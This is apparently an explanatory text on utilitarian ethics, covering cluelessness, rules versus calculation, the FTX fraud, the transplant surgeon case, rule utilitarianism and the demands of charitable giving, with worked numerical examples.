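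One objection is that if nobody knows which way the unknown effects point, they should cancel out in expectation, as they do for the old lady. DiGiovanni replies that new discoveries break this symmetry. If the donor learns of a harm from nets that nobody had suspected, this should change the donor's view of how many other unsuspected harms there are, but nobody can say by how much. This reply shows that exact cancellation is an assumption, but not that it is a worse assumption than the alternatives, particularly for someone who has to choose today.

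A second objection is that the argument would apply equally to ordinary decisions, which people make well without foreseeing every result. DiGiovanni answers that the difference is one of degree. In daily life people understand how things work and have a record of success, so gaps in their knowledge rarely change what they should do. Nobody has such a record for improving the whole future. People who have tried have repeatedly found new considerations that made a seemingly good project look bad.

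This is a reasonable distinction, but the empirical premise covers any pair of acts, so the conclusion applies to choosing between buying nets and burning the money as much as to choosing between buying nets and granting wishes. Many people will take that as evidence that a premise is false, even if they can't say which. DiGiovanni expects the most useful criticism to be about the normative premise and the claim that people shouldn't force a best guess, and admits to being relatively confused about both.

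DiGiovanni thinks honesty and compassion can still guide people who have no idea how to maximise total well-being. A donor moved by compassion for a child with malaria has a reason to buy bed nets, but that reason is no longer utilitarian.

Which step of the argument someone rejects also affects what they should do. A person who thinks they can bracket the long-run effects, leaving them out of the decision, should probably give to causes with near-term benefits. A person who trusts best guesses should weigh every consideration they can find, however strange. Someone who hopes for better evidence might save their money until they have that evidence, if they can show that saving is robustly better than giving now.

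### A competition for answers

In August 2026 the EA Forum, a website for people who try to use evidence to do as much good as they can, held a week of debate on DiGiovanni's argument. *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (EA Forum, 2026) lists the entries. The essay competition drew 76 entries (Aldred and Tremlett, *Results*, 2026). The judges were Mogensen, DiGiovanni and Jesse Clifton, who co-wrote the bracketing paper, so all three had helped make the case for cluelessness.

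Elliott Thornley won first prize with an argument that accepts imprecise probabilities. In the example of the three programmes, neither gamble beats the cautious programme on every probability. But tossing a fair coin to choose between the gambles would save five people on average, whatever the chance that the claim is true, while the cautious programme would save one. The coin toss is therefore better on every probability, and so better even by DiGiovanni's standards. Under standard assumptions, some random mixture of the other options will likewise beat any option that is never the best. So concern for everyone's well-being does justify some preferences.

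Thornley proposes that people avoid options that aren't best on any probability in their range, and choose one that is the single best on at least one. This rule would let the donor act on a best guess. Clifton called being best on some probability "a very thin form of support", because the same act may look terrible on another. The rule also doesn't help the donor choose between the nets and the wish in the model, since each is the best option on part of the range.

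Magnus Vinding, who shared second prize, criticised maximality for its sudden jumps. If the range of *p* for the nets runs from 0.3 to 0.355, the nets beat the wish at every probability in that range, and the donor must buy them. If it runs to 0.365, the donor may choose either. It is odd that such a small change turns a requirement into no preference. Vinding suggests that one act can be better than another to a degree. One formula measures this degree by dividing the difference between the midpoints of the two ranges of expected value by the sum of their half-widths.

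For the range that ends at 0.365, the nets are worth between 5.25 and 15, with a midpoint of about 10.1 and a half-width of about 4.9. The wish is worth exactly 6, so the formula gives 0.85 in favour of the nets. For the original range of 0.3 to 0.8, it gives 0.76 in favour of the wish. The formula removes the jump, but its result depends heavily on both ends of the range, which Clifton thinks are too vague to pin down in practice. Clifton also objects that adding the same background events to both options can reverse the formula's result.

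*Bottom-Up Bracketing* (2026), by the other joint winner, who writes as "Impartial Partially", defends the version of bracketing that Kollin and colleagues rejected. It returns to the case of Ann, Bob and Cara. Ann has a clear complaint if the donor chooses option B. Neither Bob nor Cara has one if the donor chooses A, because neither can say that B is better for them. If concern for others is concern for particular people, the donor should choose A, even though its total is lower. This also gives a principled reason to divide up the effects person by person.

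Mogensen replied that the verdict depends on how one picks out a person. Suppose "Twiggy" names whoever would get 20 points under option B, which is Cara if there is a flood and Bob if there isn't. Option A gives Twiggy nothing in either case, so Twiggy has a far stronger complaint against A than Ann has against B. One can object that Twiggy is a description and not a person, but the donor knows most far-future people only by such descriptions, so the question of how to pick people out can't be avoided in their case.

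DiGiovanni said the essay had made bottom-up bracketing more attractive, but still doubted that any well-motivated version would determine what donors should do, since nets seem good for some far-future people and bad for others. The judges found the winning essays promising but said their minds had not changed significantly. They did not award the largest prize, of up to $50,000, which remains open to anyone who can settle the matter.

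## Deciding by rules and habits

The comparisons of nets and wishes so far take time and assume that the donor does the sums honestly. Utilitarians recommend deciding mostly by rules and habits instead, because people who calculate before every act tend to do less good than people who don't. Multi-level utilitarianism combines this decision procedure with a utilitarian criterion of rightness.

### Why calculating often does less good

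Hooker (2020), in *The Role(s) of Rules in Consequentialist Ethics*, starts from the point that people rarely know every act open to them, or the possible consequences of each act and how likely they are. Finding out can take more time and effort than the choice justifies. In Hooker's example, someone who walks to work while choosing between two cheap bicycles loses 45 minutes a day. After 60 working days they have lost 45 hours, a bigger loss than choosing the worse bicycle could be.

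The donor's research also takes time that could go to paid work. Forty hours spent finding a charity 1% better than nets would add about 1.3 points to the gift's 132. Forty extra hours of paid work at $30 an hour would earn $1,200 before tax, which could buy enough nets to add about 21 points.

Bias is a more serious problem. Suppose a lie would make the liar 2 points better off and other people 3 points worse off in total. A liar who sees only half of the harm to others expects a net gain of half a point, and tells the lie. Hare warned in *Moral Conflicts* (1978) that people easily "cook" their moral thinking in this way, especially under stress, and thought that firm dispositions against lying exist partly to prevent it.

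The last reason, trust, is more controversial. If people knew that their neighbours would steal or break promises whenever they calculated that it was for the best, they would spend much of their time and money protecting themselves, and would make few long-term agreements. Hooker's *Rule Consequentialism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, lists Harsanyi among those who thought trust would break down, and Singer and the philosopher David Lewis among those who thought it would not. A perfect calculator would count lost trust as a harm and so would usually keep promises, but ordinary people have good reason not to rely on one another's calculations.

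### Mill's almanac

Mill's critics said that nobody has time to work out an act's effects on general happiness before doing it. In chapter 2 of *Utilitarianism*, Mill answered that one might as well reject Christianity because nobody has time to read the whole Bible before every act. He added that people have had all of human history to learn how murder and theft affect happiness.

Mill compared moral rules to the Nautical Almanac, a book of tables giving the positions of the sun, moon and stars, which sailors used to navigate. Navigation depends on astronomy, but sailors go to sea with the calculations already done. In the same way, he wrote, people "go out upon the sea of life with their minds made up" on common moral questions.

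Mill thought that accepted moral rules still had many faults and that people could improve them. But testing a rule by its effects on happiness is different from testing every act that way. He held that people need to appeal directly to happiness only when two rules conflict. He argued, for instance, that even a convenient small lie weakens people's trust in what others tell them, and that most human happiness depends on this trust. He still allowed exceptions, such as hiding information from a criminal, but wanted people to recognise them openly and define their limits so that they would not spread.

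### When to stop and calculate

Hare turned Mill's idea into a two-level theory. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles learned from their upbringing and experience. At the critical level, they work out what would be best for everyone affected, as if they might have to occupy each person's position. Hare described everyone as a mixture of an imaginary archangel, who has unlimited knowledge and no bias and so needs only critical thinking, and a "prole" (a term from George Orwell's *1984*), who can't think critically at all.

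The principles have to be simple because people must be able to learn them and apply them to new situations. Nobody could drive if they had to decide afresh at every moment what to do with the steering wheel and the brake. Hare disliked the phrase "rules of thumb" for these principles, because an engineer who departs from a rule of thumb feels no guilt. In one of his examples, a traveller lies to the guards while smuggling a woman out of East Berlin in a trunk. The traveller is sure the lie is right but feels guilty anyway, and Hare thought someone who felt nothing would be a worse person.

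On Hare's account, critical thinking is useful in three situations:

1. Two principles conflict, so the person can't follow both.
2. The case differs from the familiar ones in a way that may matter.
3. Someone is choosing which principles to live by or to teach.

Even then, people need time, information and some reason to trust their own impartiality. Hare thought no philosophical rule could determine when those conditions hold, because that depends on each person's abilities and character. People who overrate themselves risk becoming "fallen archangels".

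When choosing principles, people should consider how common each kind of case is. Suppose seat belts reduce injuries in 95% of severe collisions and increase them in the other 5%, perhaps by trapping a driver in a burning car. People should then make a habit of always wearing a seat belt, and a vivid story about a fire is not a good reason to stop.

A donor who has promised a family a wish and then learns about nets can probably keep the promise and give the next $7,500 to nets. The comparison of 132 points with 7 seems to favour breaking the promise, but people soon stop believing someone who breaks promises whenever a better use for the money appears. The donor could avoid such conflicts by adopting a rule, such as giving a tenth of each year's income to whichever charity GiveWell rates highest, and reviewing the rule every few years.

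### The fraud at FTX

Sam Bankman-Fried, who was willing to keep playing double-or-nothing with the world, also claimed to be getting rich to do as much good as possible. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, secretly passed customers' deposits to Alameda Research, a trading firm he also owned. When customers rushed to withdraw their money in November 2022, about $8 billion was missing. A jury convicted him of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison in 2024.

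Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, testified that Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian and thought that rules against lying and stealing had no place in that theory. Suppose a person in his position relies on his own calculations instead. He expects that taking $8 billion will let him give an extra $2 billion to charity if all goes well, and that he will lose the $8 billion if it doesn't. With a 10% chance of failure, the expected gain is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8, or $1 billion. With a 30% chance, the expected loss is $1 billion. The case for the theft depends on his estimate of the chance of failure, which he badly wants to be low. The calculation also leaves out the harm to every charity and cause connected with him. At the sentencing, Judge Lewis Kaplan said that Bankman-Fried had made "a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught".

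It is uncertain how far utilitarianism caused the fraud. Days after the collapse, Bankman-Fried told a Vox reporter that his talk of ethics had largely been a front.

MacAskill, who had encouraged Bankman-Fried to earn money to give away and had advised his foundation, wrote that month that people trying to do the most good should strongly oppose reasoning that the ends justify the means. He added that calculations that seem to justify harming people to get good results are almost never correct in practice. Chappell distinguished naive utilitarians, who act on whatever their first calculation favours, from prudent ones, who allow for their own unreliability and so follow rules against fraud.

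Critics reply that this condemns the fraud only as a miscalculation. Utilitarians have to say the same about a fraud certain to do the most good as they say about the bookkeeper who steals for charity, but they deny that anyone can ever know that a fraud is of this kind. Mill answered the charge that utilitarians will make exceptions for themselves by saying that every moral code with exceptions gives dishonest people excuses. That is true, but a theory that allows an exception whenever it would increase total well-being gives them more excuses than most. Utilitarians therefore have particular reason to treat honesty as a fixed rule when a lot of money is at stake and the person calculating the consequences stands to gain.

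### The surgeon

In a case that the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous, five hospital patients will die unless each receives a different organ. A healthy person who comes in for routine tests is a match for all of them. A surgeon could kill this person and use the organs to save the five patients.

The naive sum is five lives saved minus one lost, a gain of four lives, or 480 points at 120 points a life. A more careful sum allows for what could go wrong. The numbers below are invented:

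| | Expected lives |
|---|---|
| Five transplants, each with an 80% chance of working | +4 |
| Patients who would have survived anyway (10% of five) | −0.5 |
| The healthy person | −1 |
| A 10% chance of discovery, which would cost 500 lives | −50 |
| Total | −47.5 |

The 500 deaths would occur if news of the killing led a million people to put off seeing a doctor and one in 2,000 of them died as a result. Germany had a much milder scandal in 2012, when the public learned that doctors had falsified records to get their own patients organs sooner. The number of deceased organ donors fell from 1,200 in 2011 to 876 in 2013, although it was already falling before the news broke.

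On these figures, the killing does more good than harm only if the chance of discovery is below one in 200. A surgeon who puts it at one in 1,000 will expect to save two lives on balance. But if one in 50 surgeons who are that confident gets caught, the true expected loss is 7.5 lives. The surgeon can't tell from feeling confident whether the estimate is right, so following a rule against killing patients does better than calculating each time.

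Critics answer by changing the case. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, the five will recover fully, the killing will stay secret, and the surgeon knows all this with high probability. Killing then gives a net gain of four lives again, so utilitarianism implies that the surgeon would be wrong *not* to kill, which most people find appalling.

Some utilitarians accept the verdict. Hare argued that people's intuitions are reliable because they fit common cases, so an uncommon case will provoke the same horror even when the usual reasons for it are absent. He thought this also applied to Bernard Williams's example of a traveller who can save nineteen captives by shooting one. *What a way to go*, an essay on the EA Forum, also defends killing in a contrived version of the choice, and argues that utilitarians have good reasons to want laws and norms that stop people reasoning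 this way in real life.

Most people think it permissible to divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one, although the numbers are the same as in the surgeon's case. *On the Equivalence of Trolleys and Transplants* points out that attacking someone directly and harming someone as a side effect often differ greatly in how likely they are to do harm or good. A utilitarian can use that difference to explain why people react so differently to the two cases.

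These replies explain well why people would feel the horror even if utilitarianism were true, but they don't show that the horror is mistaken. A critic can say that killing the healthy person is wrong because of what it does to that person, and that a theory which has to appeal to other patients' trust gives the wrong reason.

Other consequentialists change their theory of value, counting a killing as so much worse than a death from illness that the surgeon's act is worse than letting five people die. But if the five are dying because someone tried to murder them, the surgeon prevents five killings by committing one, so the theory again favours operating. A theorist can avoid this by saying that surgeons should give extra weight to killings they commit themselves. A critic can then suppose that the surgeon attacked the five, so that operating reduces the number of killings the surgeon commits.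 Each change also moves the theory further from utilitarianism.

### Rule utilitarianism

Rule utilitarians avoid the verdict by holding that breaking a good rule is what makes an act wrong. Multi-level utilitarians treat a good rule only as a way of deciding, so they accept that an act that breaks it can still be right. On Hooker's version of rule utilitarianism, an act is wrong if it is forbidden by the code of rules whose acceptance by the overwhelming majority of each new generation would have the highest expected value.

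Hooker specifies an "overwhelming majority", roughly 90%, because a code designed for a world where everybody behaved well would need no rules about punishment. He specifies new generations because otherwise the effort of persuading sexists to change their minds would count in favour of a sexist code.

The burden of teaching a code also counts. Suppose a simple code would do 100 points of good once people accepted it, and a more complicated and demanding code would do 105. If teaching them subtracts 1 and 7 points respectively, the simple code is better, by 99 points to 98. The resulting rules are the familiar ones against killing, theft, lying and breaking promises, along with rules about caring for one's family and helping others. A rule letting surgeons kill patients whenever they judged it best would lead to many mistaken killings and frighten people away from hospitals. The best code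 would therefore leave it out, so the surgeon acts wrongly even in the critics' version of the case.

The oldest objection to rule utilitarianism is that it collapses into act utilitarianism, which judges each act by its own consequences. If stealing would do more good in some situation, then "don't steal, except in situations like this" seems a better rule than "don't steal". Adding an exception for every such situation produces a rule that permits exactly the acts with the best results. Hare agreed that the two theories are in effect the same if rules can be unlimited in detail.

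Hooker replies that the objection considers only what would happen if people complied with the rule. Nobody could learn a rule with thousands of exceptions, and people tempted to steal would convince themselves that an exception applied. Others would know this and feel less safe. A short rule therefore does more good once people accept it, even though it sometimes forbids the best act. This answer succeeds because the two theories now disagree about real cases.

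Rule-consequentialism faces the charge of incoherence. If only well-being matters, it is odd to obey a rule when breaking it would clearly produce more well-being. Hooker answers that the case for the theory starts from its impartial justification of moral rules that people already find convincing, not from a commitment to maximise well-being. *On the Incoherence Objection to Rule-Consequentialism* concludes that the problem is serious but not fatal, and that people should compare the theory as a whole with its rivals. Hooker's reply is consistent, but it offers little to someone who became a utilitarian because they thought only well-being mattered, and that person has more reason to follow Hare.

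Hooker's code also contains a rule to prevent disasters, even by breaking other rules, so that nobody has to keep a minor promise while people die. This rule doesn't make the code equivalent to act utilitarianism, because it doesn't let people break other rules just to get a slightly better result. But Hooker doesn't specify exactly how bad things must be before someone may kill an innocent person, and the answer in the surgeon case depends on whether five deaths are bad enough.

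Hooker (2026), in *Rule-consequentialism's essence and rationale*, also considers the objection that the theory is too idealistic. The best rule for a world in which nearly everyone follows it might require each person to make sacrifices for the environment, but a person who followed it alone might give up a lot and achieve nothing. Parfit answered that the best code would include a rule against making sacrifices that do no good.

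### A morality kept secret

If most people do more good by not thinking like utilitarians, perhaps only a few should know the theory. Sidgwick considered this possibility and allowed that it might be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly. For example, a government that publicly refuses to pay ransoms might save a hostage by paying once, provided no other kidnapper heard of it. Sidgwick thought the opinion that such secret acts might be right should itself stay fairly secret.

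Williams called this "Government House utilitarianism", after the residences of British colonial governors. He objected that it divides people into an elite who know the real reasons for the rules and a population who merely obey them. Because the population isn't told those reasons, it can't question them.

One reply is that no such elite exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, utilitarians can hold that nobody should use the principle of utility as a decision procedure. Secrets also leak, and people who discover that officials have been managing them will trust those officials less. Hooker requires moral rules to be suitable for public knowledge. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer instead defend Sidgwick, arguing that if an act would have the best results only when kept secret, a consequentialist has to accept that it can be right. They are correct about what the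 theory implies, but people who think their own case justifies secrecy are usually overconfident, like the surgeon, and others can be harmed when they are wrong, as Bankman-Fried's customers were.

### The calculating husband

Williams also thought some calculations are objectionable even when they give the right answer. If a man can save either his wife or a stranger from drowning, and he stops to ask whether morality permits him to choose his wife, he has "one thought too many".

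Peter Railton developed this worry in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). In his example, John seems a model husband. When a friend praises the care he takes of his wife, Anne, he explains that people should help others when they are well placed to do so, and that he knows her needs better than anyone else. Anne is hurt because she had thought he looked after her out of love, and his explanation makes her seem like a convenient person to help.

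Railton answers by describing what he calls a sophisticated consequentialist, who wants to lead a life that does the most good but doesn't aim at this in every decision. In his example, Juan does things for his wife, Linda, because he loves her. When asked how this fits with morality, Juan says the world is better when people can have relationships like theirs. He doesn't think about this when Linda needs him, but he would change how he lived if he came to believe it was false.

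Suppose Juan and Linda work in different cities, and he spends $300 on an extra visit because she is unhappy. At the donor's prices, $300 spent on nets would add about 5 points, and the visit may add far less. Railton accepts that such an act can be wrong by the utilitarian criterion and still come from the character that Juan ought to have. If Juan were able to leave Linda alone whenever that would do more good, he might be unable to love anybody, and might do less good over his lifetime. How far this excuses him depends on psychological facts that nobody has measured.

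Linda might still mind that Juan's devotion is conditional. But he would stop putting her first only if doing so were terrible for everyone else, and few people would want a husband who put them first even then.

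## Working out how much the theory asks of one person

Juan's extra visit to Linda cost $300, which would have bought 50 nets. The same comparison applies to nearly everything a well-off person buys, so a donor who has already given $7,500 to nets still has to ask how much more to give.

### Singer's argument

The best-known argument that people in rich countries should give far more than they do comes from Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*. Singer was writing in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had made refugees of at least nine million people in East Bengal, now Bangladesh. The argument runs roughly as follows:

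1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If people can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it.
3. People in rich countries can prevent such suffering and death by giving to relief agencies, without sacrificing anything comparable.
4. Therefore they ought to give.

Singer supports the second premise with an example. Someone walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning in it. Wading in will muddy their clothes, but they clearly ought to pull the child out. Singer holds that distance makes no difference, because relief agencies can now help a stranger in Bengal almost as effectively as a neighbour. He also holds that it doesn't matter how many other people could help, since each of several bystanders watching the child drown still ought to wade in.

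Singer's argument doesn't assume utilitarianism. Someone who thinks that breaking a promise is wrong in itself can count breaking one as a comparable sacrifice. Singer also leaves open whether increasing the happiness of people who are already doing well is required or merely good. Maximising utilitarianism requires it whenever it would do the most good.

The second premise is Singer's strong principle, which requires a person to keep giving until the next gift would cause them or their dependants as much suffering as it relieves. Singer accepts that this would leave them in nearly the same material circumstances as a refugee. His moderate principle requires people to prevent very bad things only when they can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant, so they may stop giving sooner. Singer thinks the strong principle is correct, and offers the moderate one to show that following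 even a weaker premise would transform rich societies.

The moderate principle gives no definite figure, because people disagree about what is morally significant. The philosopher John Arthur raised this problem, and Singer conceded in a postscript that someone could think dressing fashionably is significant without being obviously irrational. The strong principle gives a figure once we have a measure of well-being.

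### The sum on $60,000 a year

Take a person who lives alone on $60,000 a year after tax. The table uses the prices from the donor example, a neutral point of 2 and the logarithmic formula for money:

| Share given | Gift per year | Lives saved | Points gained by others | Points lost by the giver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6,000 | 1.1 | 106 | 0.03 |
| 50% | $30,000 | 5.5 | 528 | 0.21 |
| 75% | $45,000 | 8.2 | 792 | 0.42 |
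| 90% | $54,000 | 9.8 | 950 | 0.69 |

Even at 90%, other people gain more than a thousand times what the giver loses.

Under the strong principle, a person should stop giving when a dollar does as much good in their own pocket as it does when spent on nets. A dollar spent on nets adds 0.0176 points. A dollar they keep adds 0.3 divided by their yearly spending, so the two are equal when they live on $17 a year. If the value of money falls faster as people get richer, as happiness surveys suggest, the figure is about $83. Nobody could live on either sum, so in practice people may keep only what they need to stay alive, healthy and able to go on giving.

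By the same calculation, the strong principle would let the person stop giving at 50% only if saving a life cost about $9.7 million, and at 10% only if it cost about $17 million.

### Earnings and the will to go on

Spending on oneself can lead to more giving later. Someone who takes a $3,000 course that raises their take-home pay by $500 a year can donate $15,000 for nets over 30 years. Singer accepts that people who wear themselves out through overwork will be less effective. *The Demandingness Objection*, a chapter of an online textbook on utilitarianism, adds that people need to spend something on themselves to stay motivated, and that extreme self-sacrifice may put others off utilitarian causes.

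The next table compares five people over a 30-year career, with the price of a life held at $5,500. The effects on earnings and stamina are invented:

| Spends on self per year | Earns per year | Gives per year | Years of giving | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $54,000 | $60,000 | $6,000 | 30 | 33 |
| $30,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 | 30 | 164 |
| $15,000 | $60,000 | $45,000 | 30 | 245 |
| $15,000 | $42,000 | $27,000 | 30 | 147 |
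| $15,000 | $60,000 | $45,000 | 3 | 25 |

Someone who lives on $15,000 a year and donates the rest, but stops after three years, saves fewer lives than someone who gives 10% throughout their career. Living on $15,000 is also worse than living on $30,000 if it cuts the person's earnings by $18,000 a year, perhaps because they are often ill or can't afford to live near a good job.

But the risk of burning out is a weak reason to give only 10%. Someone who gives half their income for six years gives as much as someone who gives 10% for thirty, so the risk favours 10% only for people who would stop within six years. It is a better reason to give 50% instead of 75%, because someone giving 75% would have to last twenty years to match thirty years of giving half.

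The theory requires time as well as money. Working four extra hours a week at $30 an hour would bring in about $6,000 a year before tax, enough to save roughly one more life if donated. Singer concludes that, given the state of the world, people ought to work full time to relieve great suffering, resting only as much as makes them more effective.

### How other people's giving changes the answer

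A person may have to give more than an equal share of what is needed, because others won't all give theirs. According to Giving What We Can's *Finishing the fight*, the Against Malaria Foundation is about $200 million short of what it needs for net distributions in 2026. A million people could close the gap by giving $200 each, but $200 is enough from one person only if the others give it too. Singer makes a similar point about £5 gifts to Bengal. Since not everyone will give £5, someone who stops there leaves people to die whom they could have saved.

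How much other people give affects how much the theory asks of one person. Once a funding gap is filled, the next donor has to find another use for the money, which will usually do less good. GiveWell illustrates this with an imaginary programme whose first $1 million goes to the areas with the most malaria and saves a life for every $5,000. The next $2 million goes to areas with less malaria, where saving a life costs $8,000. If a whole country gave generously, each person could stop sooner, but the country would have to avoid giving so much that its economy shrank. Singer suggests that a country giving away 40% of its national income might end up giving less than if it gave 25% of a larger income.

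Large donors are already changing the figures. Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) announced in July that the philanthropic funder was raising its commitment for the year from $175 million to $1 billion. The funder also halved its standard for health and development grants, so each dollar must now do as much good as giving $1,000, rather than about $2,000, to someone who earns $50,000. GiveWell has lowered its threshold from 8 times its benchmark to 6, although cuts in foreign aid have opened new funding gaps.

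These changes hardly affect what the strong principle requires. On the logarithmic formula, a dollar does 1,000 times as much good for someone on $50 a year as for someone on $50,000. So a person whose gifts only just met Coefficient Giving's new standard would have to give until they were living on $50 a year, compared with $25 under the old standard.

### Demands from the far future

Some utilitarians say that their theory demands so much only because the world is in a bad state. If wealth were shared more equally, or if everyone who could help did, nobody would have to give up much. Mogensen argues in *Moral demands and the far future* that this is no longer true once we take later generations into account.

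The argument uses the simple economy in which people should save 97.5% of what they produce. This demand is extreme even though nobody in that economy is poor, everyone in a generation is equally rich, and every generation saves as much as it should. The demand is higher because everyone does their share, since savings go on producing benefits for centuries only if later generations keep reinvesting them. If the next generation were going to spend everything, there would be much less reason to save. Similarly, preventing human extinction this century does more good if later generations are careful too.

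Raising η would lower the saving rate, but Mogensen points out that it would also increase what rich people owe to poor people alive today, because it makes a dollar worth relatively more to the poor. If η is 2, someone who spends $36,000 a year would have to give up as much as half of it to prevent a $3.60 loss to someone who lives on $360 a year.

Mogensen admits that the model is a gross simplification, but a more realistic version by the economist James Mirrlees still implied saving up to 50% of net income. More importantly, the model describes what a whole society should save, rather than one person. By Mogensen's reasoning, one person in a society that saves much less than the model recommends has a weaker reason to save, because their heirs will probably spend the money.

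For the person on $60,000, the far future therefore matters mostly through gifts that might prevent a catastrophe. On the middle estimate in Greaves and MacAskill's pandemic example, $100 saves 180 future lives, or one for every 56 cents. At that price, almost nothing the person could buy for themselves would be worth the money. Someone who distrusts that estimate still faces the demand based on nets.

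### The demandingness objection

Critics treat these conclusions as a reason to reject the theory. For the person on $60,000, the demandingness objection is:

1. If maximising utilitarianism is true, this person acts wrongly unless they give away everything beyond what they need to stay healthy, in work and willing to go on.
2. If they give away a tenth and spend the rest on an ordinary comfortable life, they keep far more than that, and they do not act wrongly.
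3. Therefore maximising utilitarianism is false.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a utilitarian has to reject one of them. The first premise depends partly on facts, such as how much it costs to save a life and how long this person could keep giving. The second is a moral judgement that most people share. The critic doesn't need to defend somebody who gives nothing, which would be much harder after the case of the drowning child.

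People accept the second premise for at least three reasons, and answering one may not answer the others. Some think the giver has to sacrifice too much. This objection depends on the facts, and would largely disappear if saving a life cost $17 million.

Others object that the theory leaves nothing optional. The objection would apply even in a world without poverty, to choices that involve almost no sacrifice. Suppose a concert would add 0.010 points to the world's well-being and an evening with a neighbour would add 0.011. A maximising utilitarian must say that going to the concert is wrong. On this view, someone who gives away half their income and saves five or six lives a year also acts wrongly if they could have given more.

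In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), written with Smart, Williams objects that utilitarians require people to set aside the projects and ties that give their lives meaning. In one of his examples, George is a chemist in poor health with small children, and he can't find work. An older colleague offers him a well-paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who will pursue the research with more enthusiasm. A utilitarian would say that George should obviously take the job.

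Williams objects that George must treat a conviction he has built his life around as one satisfaction among many, to be dropped because of what somebody else would do. He calls this "in the most literal sense, an attack on his integrity". George's sacrifice can't be the whole problem, because the job would solve his family's money troubles. Williams also denies that the problem is how bad George would feel, since a utilitarian has already counted his feelings and found that other things outweigh them.

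The same complaint applies to personal ties. Suppose the person on $60,000 pays $2,000 a year for a carer to visit their father. If spent on nets, that money would add about 35 points, probably far more than the visits do. A utilitarian counts the father as one possible beneficiary among millions, even though his child goes to work for his sake.

Williams allows that other considerations may outweigh integrity. He thinks the utilitarian is probably right about Jim, the traveller who can save nineteen captives by shooting one. He also counts the pursuit of danger and devotion to one's own genius as possible commitments, and gives no rule for how much others may lose for the sake of a commitment. His argument gives strong grounds for doubting that George's choice is obvious, but weaker grounds for keeping money that would save a child.

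In *Moral Saints*, the philosopher Wolf (1982) asks whether anyone should want to live as the theory demands. A moral saint is someone whose every action is as morally good as possible. A saint who spends all their time feeding the hungry and raising money for Oxfam has none left to read Victorian novels, play the oboe or play tennis. Wolf finds such a life "strangely barren" and is glad that neither she nor the people she cares about most are saints.

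A utilitarian can reply that hobbies make people happy and may help them do more good. Wolf accepts this, but thinks it justifies spending only a small, closely monitored amount of time on them, because the happiness lost by giving up the rest would be tiny compared with the good that time could do for people who are starving or homeless. Utilitarians would also have to value their hobbies as contributions to the general happiness and be ready to drop them whenever something else contributed more, whereas someone who grows roses because they are beautiful doesn't think of them that way.

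Wolf argues that the most moral life need not be the best life to aim at, and that people can have good reasons, not especially selfish ones, for choosing another. She doesn't conclude that utilitarianism is false. Someone who agrees with her can accept that giving away nearly everything would be morally best, and still choose to keep enough for their own interests, such as playing the oboe.

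## Replies that reduce what the theory asks

Many utilitarians agree with their critics that someone who earns $60,000 a year and gives away a tenth of it does nothing wrong. They then have to deny that utilitarianism implies otherwise. The least drastic way to do this is to keep the theory unchanged and dispute how much good one person can do.

### Mill on public benefactors

In chapter 2 of *Utilitarianism*, Mill answered critics who thought it too much to ask people always to act for the good of society. He thought that people, except about one in a thousand, rarely have the chance to be a "public benefactor" on a large scale. The rest of the time, they need to consider only the few people whose happiness their acts affect.

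That may have been roughly true in 1861, but charities have since made it cheap to help strangers. GiveWell estimates that in 2022–2024 saving a life cost an average of $4,500 through payments that encourage parents to vaccinate infants, $4,000 through malaria medicine, and $3,500 through vitamin A supplements, compared with $5,500 for nets. At $3,500, someone who saved $10 a month could pay to save a life after about 29 years. Later gifts may cost more per life, but the opportunities are not rare, as GiveWell aims to grant at least $2.5 billion in new malaria funding between 2027 and 2032.

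Exhaustion is a better reason to give less. But it supports giving only a tenth just for people who would burn out within about six years if they gave half, and *The Demandingness Objection* concedes that most people could do more than they do now.

### Jackson on friends and family

Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, argues that utilitarians have good reason to concentrate on the people they know, because they can better predict what will help them. He compares this to policing a football crowd, where an inspector could let officers roam and help wherever they think they can do the most good, or give each officer one section of the ground. Sections usually work better, because officers get to know their own part of the crowd and nobody assumes that somebody else is dealing with a fight. On this view, families and friendships similarly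 divide up the work of caring for people.

Crooked Timber (2003), a blog written by academics, calls this a bold claim about the moral efficiency of everyone looking after their own. The claim is convincing for time and attention. A father who spends the evening with his daughter knows what frightens her and can comfort her better than a stranger could.

The argument is much weaker for money. If the donor gives the $7,500 to a friend who lives on $30,000 a year, the gain is about 0.07 points by the logarithmic formula. Nets would add 132 points, roughly 2,000 times as much, even after allowing for nets that nobody uses. Knowing a friend well can't make up for a difference that large. Dividing a crowd into sections also works only if every section has an officer with the right equipment, but many parents who know exactly what their children need can't afford it.

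Mulgan (1994), in *The Demands of Consequentialism*, rejects this reply because he finds it fairly obvious that the best aid agencies do more good with money than givers could do within their own privileged circles. Even if disputing the facts shows that the theory asks for somewhat less of a person's time, it still asks for almost as much of their money.

### Asking only for enough

In 1984 the philosopher Michael Slote proposed satisficing consequentialism, which permits an act if its consequences are good enough, even if another act would have better ones. Nilekani, in *Second Order Consequentialism*, points out that this makes room for supererogatory acts, which go beyond what morality requires.

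How much people must still give depends on the threshold. If "enough" means adding 100 points of well-being a year, the person on $60,000 has to give about $5,700, a little under a tenth of their income. If it means half of the 950 points they could add by giving 90%, they have to give about $27,000. The theory gives no reason to prefer either threshold. Any exact threshold also makes tiny differences decisive. If the threshold is 100 points, a gift that adds 99 points is wrong and one that adds 100 is permissible, although the second is only $57 larger.

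Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, raises a more damaging objection, that every version of satisficing permits people to prevent a better outcome by bringing about a worse one. Suppose a neighbour is about to give $15,000 for nets, which would add 264 points. A satisficer with a threshold of 100 points could talk the neighbour into giving only half. The remaining 132 points still exceed the threshold, so the satisficer may do this for no reason, even though on average 1.4 more people will die.

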